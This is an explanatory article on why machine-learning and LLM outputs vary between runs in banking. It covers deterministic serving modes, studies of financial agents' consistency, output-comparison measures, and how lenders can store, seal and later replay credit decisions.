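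The percentages probably count every transaction on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed, in which case two networks picked at random would disagree less often. GCN was also much worse at the task, averaging 0.54 out of 1, against 0.80 for GraphSAGE, on a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit transactions caught. A weak model leaves more cases close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights is enough to change their classification.

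As with the manufacturer's boosted trees, the bank needs the training data and seeds only if it wants to repeat the training. Developers can make even LLM training repeatable. For example, LMSYS reports that two training runs of Qwen3-8B followed identical curves. But if a model trained with seed 17 blocks a customer's payment and one trained with seed 18 lets it through, the bank still has no good reason to prefer seed 17. Averaging the scores of many trained networks would make the decision less dependent on the seed, but the bank would have to run all of them.

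### Causes outside the arithmetic

An LLM's prompt can change even when the user's question does not. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and gives them to an LLM to use in its answer. Suppose a bank's system ranks passages from its lending policy by how well they match an employee's question and gives the LLM the best five. If the fifth and sixth are nearly tied, a newly added document or a rounding difference can make them swap places, so the LLM receives a different prompt. Reordering the same five passages can also change the answer. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they guarantee the same output only for the same prompt.

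Live data can also change the output. An agent that looks up an applicant's overdrafts may find seven in December and eight in January. Both counts are correct, but without a copy of the data the agent retrieved, nobody can tell whether the model or the data changed.

In fraud detection, the order in which data arrive can also change the output. Some graph networks keep a running memory of each account and update it after every transaction. If €9,000 enters and leaves an account at almost the same moment, small network delays may determine which transfer the system processes first, and this can change the memory. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem but note that nobody has published a measurement of it in a live anti-money-laundering system. They suspect an effect at least as large as the 4% that Zhang and colleagues found in LLMs. The analogy is weak, because swapping two transactions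 changes the input, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the rounding. A bank can avoid the problem by processing transactions strictly in timestamp order, which slows the system down, or it can record the order it used.

When a bank uses an LLM through a provider's servers, the provider can also change the system without changing its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several examples from 2026. On 3 February the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. OpenAI doesn't describe how this affected outputs, but a faster method may well add numbers in a different order. On 13 March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. On 25 September it fixed another image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A bank that had GPT-6 Sol read the same scanned payslip on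 24 and 26 September was therefore using a different system each time.

OpenAI announced these changes in its changelog, but a bank could have missed them if nobody there was following it. Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. For example, "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October and again on 24 November. OpenAI recommends other models for business use. A model name with a fixed date keeps referring to the same model until the provider retires it, but the software and hardware that run the model may still change.

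### Deterministic modes in late 2026

A bank that runs an open LLM on its own or rented GPUs can make the model's output deterministic, within limits. The two main options, vLLM and SGLang, are widely used open-source programs for serving LLMs. Both have a deterministic mode, which is off by default.

According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta, more than a year after the developers started work on it. It once required the newest NVIDIA GPUs, but now also runs on older ones and on AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and OpenAI's open gpt-oss. When a model is split across GPUs, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order. But the stated guarantee covers batch size and request order, so moving from four GPUs to eight may still change the output. The developers give no current figure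 for how much the feature slows down a model. Their list of remaining work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), includes support for speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up LLMs by having a smaller model draft tokens for the larger one to check.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works at temperatures above zero. SGLang adds seed-dependent noise to the token scores, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer, and a new seed gives a different one. A bank could therefore generate five different drafts of a report and later reproduce them all. In 2025 the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but it now supports at least some of these models.

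The leading commercial models offer less control than their predecessors. OpenAI used to recommend setting a seed and checking the "system fingerprint", a code that changed when the company altered the model or its servers. If everything matched, outputs would "mostly be identical", according to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, for customers who use the models through its cloud, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the company has since marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

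OpenAI and Anthropic are also withdrawing the temperature setting. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. For other models in the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the setting from requests unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol does not allow them to turn it off. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature and two related settings, and its servers reject some values. According to a reply in the forum thread *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible*, Google's Gemini accepted a seed in 2025, but only through Google's own software development kit.

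So a bank that uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot request greedy decoding. With GPT-6 Astra, it also can't see token probabilities, which would have shown whether a word in a customer's file was much more probable than the next candidate or only a hundredth of a percentage point ahead.

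## Measuring whether a language model is consistent enough

A bank that cannot request greedy decoding can still send the same prompt many times and count how often the answers agree. The count depends on how the bank defines agreement. Khatchadourian and Franco, the IBM employees who called the largest LLM they tested "non-compliant", counted answers as agreeing only if every character matched.

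### The five-model experiment

Khatchadourian and Franco gave five LLMs three tasks. The first was to answer questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using RAG. The second was to write short client messages in a fixed format with a set disclaimer. The third was to turn plain requests, such as adding up a region's transactions, into SQL database queries. Each LLM did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The retrieval software broke ties in a fixed order, so every run received the same passages.

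To compare two outputs, they used the normalised edit distance:

$$d(a, b) = \frac{E(a, b)}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

E is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn text *a* into text *b*. The main results give the percentage of runs in which E is zero.

| Model | Annual reports, temperature 0 | SQL, temperature 0 | Client messages, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 |
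|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Sixteen matches out of 16 are weaker evidence than "100%" suggests. The paper's 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of 80.6%, and a model whose output differed on one run in five would still produce 16 matches in a row about 3% of the time. To raise the lower bound to 99%, a bank would need about 380 runs, all matching, and the result would apply only to the prompts and computing environment it had tested. The small LLMs that Zhou and colleagues tested also matched on every run until the number of GPUs changed.

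### Does size explain the difference?

The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the two smallest models is far too wide to be due to chance. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute it to model size. They call nondeterminism at this scale "an emergent property of model architecture" and conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work.

But the five LLMs come from five developers and differ in more than size. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers, which makes its outputs longer, and longer outputs tend to vary more. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four ran on IBM's cloud. Granite's outputs there were identical on every run, so the cloud alone cannot explain the variation in other models, but a provider may run each model on different GPUs and with different traffic.

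The middle of the table also fits the theory poorly. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, did as well as the small models on two of the three tasks. Its 12 matches out of 16 on the annual reports could be due to chance, because Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses for other comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference.

GPT-OSS-120B also had more matches on SQL at temperature 0.2 (5 out of 16) than at zero (2 out of 16). That difference is probably chance, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the model scored 12.5% on all tasks at both temperatures. It also suggests that random sampling added little to the variation already there.

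The paper itself cites the Thinking Machines Lab analysis, which attributes the inconsistency to batching. That company's batch-invariant kernels made a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B produce identical output across runs. *CoRun* (2026) reports deterministic output from three large models with a different method, which controls how the server groups its calculations. This method processes 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant software. Size therefore doesn't prevent a bank from getting identical output from an LLM across runs, as long as the bank controls the server.

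Small LLMs also vary without such precautions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, at temperature zero, changed its answer from the 58th token onward when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together. Three other batches gave the original answer. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three small local models at temperature zero gave identical raw output for only 100 of 180 pairs of identical prompts.

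What the models write may better explain why some vary more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding disturbs the token probabilities of different models by similar amounts. The effect is negligible for tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible, and largest for those with probabilities between 20% and 80%. On this account, a model that writes long answers with many tokens in that range will vary more than one that writes a short query, whatever their sizes.

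### The follow-up on agents

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, January 2026) extended the work to agents, using three benchmarks of 50 invented cases each. In one, the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate a suspicious transaction. In another, it had to approve, modify or reject a trade that might breach a portfolio's limits. In the third, it had to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data. The agent could call simulated tools, such as a sanctions check.

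Decision determinism was the share of cases in which every run produced the same decision. A stricter measure also required the agent to call the same tools in the same order. Faithfulness was meant to measure whether the evidence from the tools supported each claim in the answer. Because the method checked claims one at a time, it could miss a reversed relationship, such as an answer saying that a rate rise caused inflation when, according to the evidence, inflation caused the rate rise.

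The workshop abstract for *Replayable Financial Agents* reports a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness across 74 combinations of model and task. If that correlation holds, a bank that chose a consistent agent would also tend to get a better-grounded one. The abstract also reports that models of 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully deterministic, while those above 120 billion needed validation samples 3.7 times as large.

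Khatchadourian has since abandoned most of this. A later version, based on 4,705 runs, found a correlation of −0.11 between determinism and accuracy, with a confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31, so the data did not establish a relationship in either direction. The version of 22 October 2026 drops the pooled correlation. It also explains that the "faithfulness score" in the original logs recorded only whether a decision matched the author's label for the case, so it measured accuracy, not whether evidence supported the decision.

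The figure of 3.7 has a simpler problem. The formula for the sample-size factor was

$$\phi = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{0.1}$$

where σ² is the variance of a model's drift rate across its test configurations. A drift rate lies between zero and one, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25 and the factor cannot exceed 3.5. The formula also rewards the wrong thing. A model that drifted on every run of every task would have a variance of zero and a factor of 1, the same as a perfectly consistent model. Zhou and colleagues repeated the 3.7 in their survey. Khatchadourian removed it in October, describing the method as unvalidated.

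The October version also drops the claim about size. It recommends no model size and says that the experiments cannot separate the effects of the model, the prompts and the provider's settings. The expanded tests showed how a small model can be perfectly consistent by favouring one answer. Qwen2.5-7B chose "investigate" for 76% of the suspicious transactions. It repeated its decision on all 50 but was right on only 38% of them, not much better than guessing among three options. The same Granite model also differed in how deterministic it was on IBM's cloud and on a local machine, which suggests that the serving software matters.

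### Tests of 2026 models

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) identified another fault in the earlier comparison. The software had left the temperature setting out of its requests to Claude, although the logs recorded a temperature of zero. Ordinary sampling may therefore explain much of Claude's apparent inconsistency.

The same paper tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 23 July 2026. Each model worked through the 50 transaction cases and the 50 data cases three times. The score for a case was the share of runs that gave the most common decision, so a two-to-one split scored 67% instead of counting as a failure. On the transaction cases, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash model scores 89% by this measure, but 68% if all runs must agree.

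GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95% on the more lenient measure and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94%. If every disagreement was two runs against one, GPT-5.6 Terra's three runs disagreed in about one case in seven, and Claude Sonnet 5's in about one in six.

The steps behind the decisions varied much more. Agreement on the tools and their order was 69% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 67% for Claude Sonnet 5. It fell to 52% and 45% when the comparison included the agent's inputs to each tool. With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%. Some of these differences are harmless, such as the wording of a note to a colleague, but others affect the evidence. In one data case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. One run searched the history with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in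 escalation.

Nobody seems to have repeated the original five-model comparison while varying only size. Evidence from other kinds of work points the other way, although it concerns repeated success rather than identical text. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) had agents attempt long software workflows five times each. When a task counted only if all five attempts succeeded, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 26 points, while the strongest models lost two to four.

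Averages can hide much of this variation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of any model but the least stable results on individual tasks. *QuantEval* (2026) found that three commercial models' average scores on financial questions barely moved between runs at a temperature of 0.7. That would reassure someone choosing a model, but a refused applicant could not learn from it whether another run would have approved the loan. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) gave 32 real credit applications to groups of agents built on two small Llama models. Some set-ups looked stable overall because they answered nearly every application the same way.

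A model can keep the same general trading style and still produce different results from run to run. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each behaved similarly on average at different temperatures, but that repeated runs with identical settings produced different trades and returns.

The lack of a temperature setting on newer models may matter less than it seems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared nine models without the setting to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, and Claude's answers were no more consistent across repeated runs than the others'. Some models accept the setting but ignore it, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes of DeepSeek's reasoning model. A log that records a temperature of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model used it.

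### Comparing two outputs

Suppose a bank's LLM reads the file of the applicant whose debt payments take 46% of income and writes: "Refuse the loan. Debt payments take 46% of income." The table compares this text with three possible outputs from a second run. A human reader judges whether each one has the same meaning as the first text.

| Second run | Edit distance | Identical text | Same facts | Same decision | Same meaning |
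|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the loan. Debt payments take 46% of income. | 0.10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse the loan. Debt payments take 64% of income. | 0.04 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Approve the loan. Debt payments take 46% of income. | 0.12 | No | Yes | No | No |

Exact matching rejects all three, so it catches the false figure and the reversed decision but treats a harmless synonym as an equally serious failure. Edit distance is worse because it rates the false figure as the smallest change. Swapping the digits takes two edits in 50 characters, while replacing "Refuse" with "Decline" takes five edits in 51.

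Khatchadourian and Franco also define a measure of factual drift that compares the numbers and citations in two answers. It detects the 64% but not the reversed decision, because both texts contain the same number. They describe a 5% tolerance, based on what accountants treat as material. Under that tolerance, 44% and 46% would count as the same, although the difference would decide the case at a lender with a 45% limit.

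A test that compares only decisions would miss the false 64%. It would also pass a second run that refused the loan because of seven overdrafts, although a system that changes its reasons between runs is not reproducible.

Software usually compares meanings by converting each text into a long list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Zhou and colleagues average this similarity over all pairs of runs and call the result pairwise semantic determinism. They warn that ordinary words can dominate the score and hide a changed name or amount, so the software might well accept the 64% that a human reader would reject.

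The measure can still reveal differences that exact matching misses. In the test with suspicious-activity reports, Qwen2.5-7B produced identical text on one and four GPUs for 85% of the reports, and InternLM2.5 did so for 82%. The average similarity was 0.99 for Qwen and 0.88 for InternLM. Because identical texts score 1, the outputs that differed must have averaged about 0.93 for Qwen and about 0.33 for InternLM. Qwen's differences were mostly in wording, while InternLM's were often in substance.

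### Should outputs have to be identical?

Equal treatment is one argument for requiring identical outputs, though it requires only the same decision and reasons, not the same wording. If two applicants submit the same figures and only one gets a loan, the difference is luck, and the bank cannot justify it to the applicant it refused.

Deterministic systems are also easier to test. Software teams rerun old cases after every update, and if a system is deterministic, any changed output proves that something in the system has changed. This is much harder to establish with a hosted LLM. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The testers could not tell whether the hosted model had changed or whether it simply varied more than the first three runs had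 shown. A bank that saw such a drop in its own tests would have the same problem.

A bank can estimate the average error rate of a partly random system by testing more cases, much as it validates default forecasts without knowing which borrowers will default. But it cannot tell a particular customer what decision another run would have produced. An earlier version of Khatchadourian's paper on agents overstated the problem by arguing that nobody can validate the accuracy of a nondeterministic system in a regulated setting.

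Identical outputs also help to expose tampering, because rerunning the model can then reveal even a single altered word in the file. If the outputs vary, an employee who edited the file can blame the model for the difference. Checking only that the decision or the meaning matches could miss changes to the wording. A bank with a tamper-evident log depends less on this check.

A consistent system can still be wrong, so a bank that chooses the more consistent of two systems may choose the less accurate one. Khatchadourian compared two automatic checks on whether a banking agent had enough evidence to act, for example to change a customer's email address. One check used an LLM, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to write a verdict. The other used Jev, a model that only chooses among fixed answers. Both judged 108 invented situations three times. Jev's verdicts agreed with each other 98.7% of the time and the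 LLM's 93.1%, but only 55% of Jev's verdicts matched the written rule, compared with 83% of the LLM's. Jev was wrong all three times in 46 situations, and the LLM in nine.

Consistent errors are easier to find than intermittent ones. A loan officer who sees the same false reason in 40 refusals will probably notice it, and the bank can then correct all 40. Errors that come and go may look like isolated slips. This is a good reason to value consistency once a system is reasonably accurate, but it does not justify accepting an inaccurate system because it is consistent.

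Forcing identical outputs can also hide uncertainty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, gives the example of a recipe in which the next ingredient is "butter" with a probability of 50.0% and "eggs" with 49.9%. Greedy decoding writes "butter" every time, so the reader never learns how close the choice was. Close cases account for much of the variation in practice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev graded the same answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of them. In all of those cases, the average probability of a pass was between 40% and 60%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two older OpenAI models that compared pairs of answers. Each model gave the same verdict every time on roughly three in ten questions, but on a few questions its verdicts split almost evenly.

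So a lender can use variation in a model's answers to decide which applications to pass to a loan officer. It can get the same warning in a way an examiner could later reproduce, by recording the model's probabilities or by generating several answers from known seeds and checking whether they agree. The objection to determinism therefore applies only to relying on one greedy answer. A bank that uses the latest commercial models may have neither the probabilities nor the seeds, in which case it can only run the model repeatedly and compare the answers.

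The comparison with human reviewers also counts against a strict rule. Two loan officers can disagree about an unstable work history, and the same officer may judge it differently on different days. Banks have never had to show that an officer would reach the same view four years later. The EU's right to human review even depends on the possibility that a second look will change the result. Still, a model may handle thousands of applications that no officer sees, and a bank can reduce a model's variation in ways that it cannot with people. Human inconsistency is therefore a reason to tolerate some variation in a model's decisions, but not variation that the bank could easily remove.

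### Matching the measure to the task

Identical outputs across runs are worth having where they are easy to achieve, as with decision trees, but they should be required only where the exact text or figure matters. For other tasks, a bank can choose a consistency measure based on the harm that would follow if two runs differed.

| Task | What repeated runs should share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
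| Grading a borrower with decision trees | The grade | Digits too small to affect it |
| Copying figures from payslips or accounts | Every figure, exactly | Layout |
| Drafting a refusal notice | The decision and the principal reasons | Other wording |
| Writing to clients | All facts, and any required disclaimer word for word | Other wording |
| Querying a database for a regulatory report | The resulting figures | The text of the query |
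| Answering staff questions about annual reports | Facts and citations | Wording |
| Assessing suspicious transactions with an agent | The decision, the required checks and their results | The order of independent checks |
| Proposing trades | Compliance with limits, and a similar range of gains and losses | Individual orders |

The choice matters in Khatchadourian and Franco's SQL test because two queries can look different and return the same total. The 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B therefore doesn't measure how often a report would have contained a different number. Their separate check on the totals accepts errors of up to 5%, which is too loose for many reports. It would accept €630,000 as the capital for the manufacturer's loan when the right figure is €656,000.

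For agents, Khatchadourian suggests reviewing cases where the decision stays the same but the steps change. In the July test, that would have meant reviewing about two-thirds of the cases with unanimous decisions. A bank would probably need a narrower rule, such as flagging a case only if a run skipped a required check or received different evidence.

Any such comparison also depends on complete records. In another experiment, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, making the same deletions in every repeat of a case. Agreement stayed at 100% because all the records of a case had the same gap. Comparing the records with a second log, made by the software that ran the tools, exposed every deletion.

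## Storing decisions so that they can be checked years later

An examiner who asks in 2030 about a loan that the bank refused in 2026 can check only what the bank kept. To reconstruct the decision, the bank needs a record of all the inputs and outputs. Replaying it also requires working copies of whatever did the calculation, which is much harder to arrange if the calculation ran on another company's servers.

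### What to keep

| Item | For reconstruction | What replay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the bank knew them at the time | Values and source documents | A form the old software can read |
| Feature code, which turns raw data into model inputs | Version, and the definition of each input | The code itself |
| Model | Name and version | The weights |
| Software and hardware | Little or nothing | Versions of all libraries, type and number of processors, batch settings |
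| Prompt | Full text | The settings actually sent with it |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the LLM received, in order | Nothing more |
| Tool results | Every call and every response | A rule for calls with no stored response |
| Output | The raw text or score | Nothing more |
| Reasons given | The reasons, the method and the reference group | The explanation software and its seed |
| Human overrides | Who, when, why, and what they had seen | Nothing, since nobody can rerun a person |

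Feature code is easy to forget. A scorecard that penalises overdrafts needs a program to count them. If an account drops below zero on Friday and recovers on Monday, one version of the program might count one overdraft and the next version three. The same scorecard would then give the same bank statements two different scores.

The bank should store an LLM's raw answer as well as the decision that software extracts from it. In Khatchadourian's tests of agents on suspicious transactions, software looked for one of three permitted decisions in each answer and recorded "investigate" if it found none. The logs don't show when this happened, so a model that kept producing unreadable answers would look like one that consistently chose to investigate.

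### A sample record

Take the applicant who scored 560 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 600. Suppose that the lender is American, that an LLM read the applicant's documents, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, personal loan of $15,000, received 1 December 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Documents | Application form, three payslips, 12 months of bank statements, all stored as received |
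| Credit-bureau report | Full copy, retrieved at 14:03; score 712 |
| LLM request | Claude Fable 5.2; full text of prompt version 14; no temperature sent; provider's request number |
| LLM answer | Pay $3,000 a month (payslip 3, page 1); debt payments $1,380 a month; seven overdrafts; job began 1 April 2026; savings $12,000 |
| Feature code | Release 88. Debt payments 46% of income; eight months in job; savings worth four months' pay |
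| Scorecard | Version 7. Debts 70, overdrafts 65, job 95, bureau score 180, savings 150; total 560 |
| Reasons | Shortfall against applicants who just passed: debts 48 points, overdrafts 40, time in job 15 |
| Human review | Loan officer D. Marsh, 15:20. Saw the LLM's answer and the score, did not open the payslips. No override |
| Notice | Sent 15 December 2026; copy attached |
| Seal | Digest of the previous record; digest of this one |

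Systems often omit details like the line about the payslips. Without that line, an examiner would know that Marsh approved the refusal but not whether Marsh could have noticed a mistake.

Files like this need little space. If the scans bring each file to 5 megabytes, 300,000 applications take up 1.5 terabytes. A model of 400 trees with 16 leaves each should fit in about a megabyte, so a bank that uses one can easily keep every version it has run.

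### Two dates for each fact

The sample record contains copies of the inputs. Some systems store only a link to the customer database, which is risky because the database changes. Suppose the applicant had paid off a car loan on 25 November 2026, cutting the debt payments to $1,000 a month, but the lender did not enter this until 10 January 2027. A database that keeps only the latest figure for each customer would now show $1,000. An examiner who recalculated the score from that figure would get debt payments of 33% of income, 605 points and an approval, and might conclude that the lender had made a mistake.

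A bi-temporal database avoids this by recording separately when a fact held and when the firm learned it:

| Monthly debt payments | Held from | Held until | Entered on | Replaced on |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| $1,380 | 1 June 2026 | Open | 1 December 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| $1,380 | 1 June 2026 | 25 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | – |
| $1,000 | 25 November 2026 | Open | 10 January 2027 | – |

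The examiner can now see from the rows on file on 1 December 2026 that the lender believed the figure was $1,380 when it refused the loan. The rows on file today show that the correct figure for that date was $1,000. The lender scored the application correctly on the information it had, although the applicant has a good case for a new decision.

The dates show when somebody entered a figure, but not when the lender could have known it. If a letter about the car loan arrived on 28 November and lay in a tray for six weeks, the table would look the same. Anyone with enough access to the database could also backdate a row.

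### Hash chains

A hash chain makes backdating and other alterations visible because each record's digest, a short value computed by a hash function, also depends on the previous digest. In a toy version, the chain starts at 100. For each applicant, the lender adds the score to the previous digest, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. Three applicants score 612, 605 and 640. The lender refuses the second by mistake, and an employee later changes the 605 to 560 to hide the mistake.

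| Entry | Original score | Original digest | Altered score | Recalculated digest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 612 | 344 | 612 | 344 |
| 2 | 605 | 113 | 560 | 448 |
| 3 | 640 | 861 | 640 | 256 |

The alteration changes the digest of the second entry and of every entry after it. If the lender gave its auditor the final digest, 861, at the time, the auditor can tell that someone has since changed the log. The toy function has only 1,000 possible digests, so a forger would soon find a false score that gives the same digest. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed so that nobody could find such a match.

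The outside copy is essential because an employee who controls the log can otherwise recalculate everything from the second entry onward and produce a consistent chain. Even with the copy, the chain can't show that 605 was the right score or that the lender logged every application. Khatchadourian points out that digests can reveal a change, but explaining the change requires the content itself. Hash functions can also become less secure over time, so a bank that has to keep the terms of a ten-year swap until 2041 should plan to seal its old logs again with a newer function.

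### Models that retire before the examiner arrives

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027, and customers will get at least 60 days' notice of its retirement. After that, requests to it fail. For the refused applicant, the dates could work out as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 reads the documents and the scorecard gives 560 |
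| 15 December 2026 | The lender sends the notice |
| 10 September 2027 | Latest date for notice if the model retires as early as possible |
| 9 November 2027 | Earliest retirement of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 15 January 2029 | Regulation B generally stops requiring the lender to keep the file |
| December 2030 | The examiner asks about the refusal |
| December 2031 | The applicant's right to sue expires |

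Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after 14 months. If Claude Fable 5.2 lasts as long, it will have been retired for almost three years when the examiner arrives. By then, a lender that kept only what Regulation B requires would have neither the model nor the file.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Its schedule sometimes gives less notice than that. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later.

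Google's developer service could mislead a bank that reruns an old prompt, because it now sends requests for several deprecated Gemini models to newer ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October requests for it went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google said in September that its 2.5 models were not deprecated, but Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Without an error message to alert it, the bank would be comparing two different models and could easily mistake a changed answer for instability in the first.

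Cloud companies that resell models have their own timetables for retiring them. Microsoft's policy is to retire generally available models 18 months after launch, with no extensions. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved standard customers to GPT-5.1, though customers can choose to have their deployment stop working instead. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, once the notice period has begun for a model launched on Amazon's cloud on or after 7 September 2026, existing customers who don't use it for 15 days may lose access. A bank that keeps an old model only for occasional examinations could easily lose it this way.

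| Service | Notice | After retirement | Example of a model's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models | Requests fail | GPT-5, 16 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months |
| Google, developer service | Varies | Some requests go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8 weeks |
| Microsoft, cloud | Date known from launch, reminder 60 days before | Automatic upgrade, or requests fail | GPT-4.1, 18 months |
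| AWS | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail without a private arrangement | Depends on the model |

### Keeping access, or doing without

The cheapest remedy is to rely on the record instead of replaying the LLM. This is enough for rules that require records, such as those on trades and on Basel rating histories. The lender can't later test whether the LLM would give the same answer again, but if it sends a sample of applications to the LLM 20 times each in the week of the decision and stores the answers, an examiner can see in 2030 how much they varied.

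A bank could also try to buy continued access. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements with a model's provider. Neither publishes a price. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make old models available again, but a bank can't rely on that hope for compliance. Even with a contract, the old weights might run on new hardware and software in 2030, so the model's wording could still differ from the original. Reserving capacity for years to answer a handful of questions also seems poor value. A right to have the provider rerun a few dozen cases on request would suit banks better, but none of these policies offers one.

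Open-weight models solve the access problem, because a bank can keep its own copy for as long as it likes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, trailed the best closed models by 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January on its own index. These are general measures, so a bank would have to test the models on its own documents, but a delay of a few months is unlikely to matter much for reading payslips. The bank can also switch to a newer model for new applications whenever it wants and archive the old one.

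Running the archived model may cost far more than storing it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about as much as the files of 300,000 applicants. But its developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. A bank could rent them for a day, but if it couldn't find the same type of chip in 2030, the model's wording might again differ. A smaller model that runs on a single GPU would be much easier to preserve, if it reads the documents accurately enough.

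### Letting the LLM read and a scorecard decide

Replaying the LLM matters less in a hybrid design like the one in the sample record, where the LLM only fills in a form and a fixed scorecard determines the decision. In 2030 the examiner can recalculate the score by hand and compare the form with the payslips, even if Claude Fable 5.2 is no longer available.

An extraction error can still change the decision. Suppose the examiner opens the third payslip and finds that the LLM copied the basic pay of $3,000 from page 1 but missed the monthly shift allowance of $1,000 on page 2. The lender's policy counts that allowance as income.

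| | Income the LLM found | Actual income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly income | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | 34.5% |
| Points for debt payments | 70 | 115 |
| Total | 560 | 605 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

Replay would probably have missed this, because the scorecard gives 560 every time the income is $3,000, and the LLM might overlook page 2 every time too. The applicant might not notice either, because the US notice gives "debt payments too high for your income" as a reason without stating the income. The European letter at least includes the 46%, which an applicant could question.

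The lender could have caught the error on the day. With a scorecard this simple, software can work out which single figure, if changed, would reverse a refusal. An income above $3,943 would have reversed this one, so the system could have prompted Marsh to check the pay before confirming. It could also have compared the payslips with the deposits in the bank statements.

Some extraction errors are disagreements about definitions. Suppose the applicant sends a sister $380 a month. Debt payments take 46% of the applicant's income if the transfer repays a loan, but only 33% if it is a gift, which is low enough to pass. The bank statements don't show which it is, so an LLM that classifies the transfer in effect decides the application. The lender should either write a rule for such transfers and store it with the prompt, or send them to a loan officer.

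### Replaying an agent

An agent chooses what to look up, so its record must contain every tool call with its inputs, response and any errors. Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to replay an agent's decision. In a live rerun, the agent calls the tools again, and a different result may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, software gives the agent the stored responses or a frozen copy of the environment, so changed data can't explain a different result.

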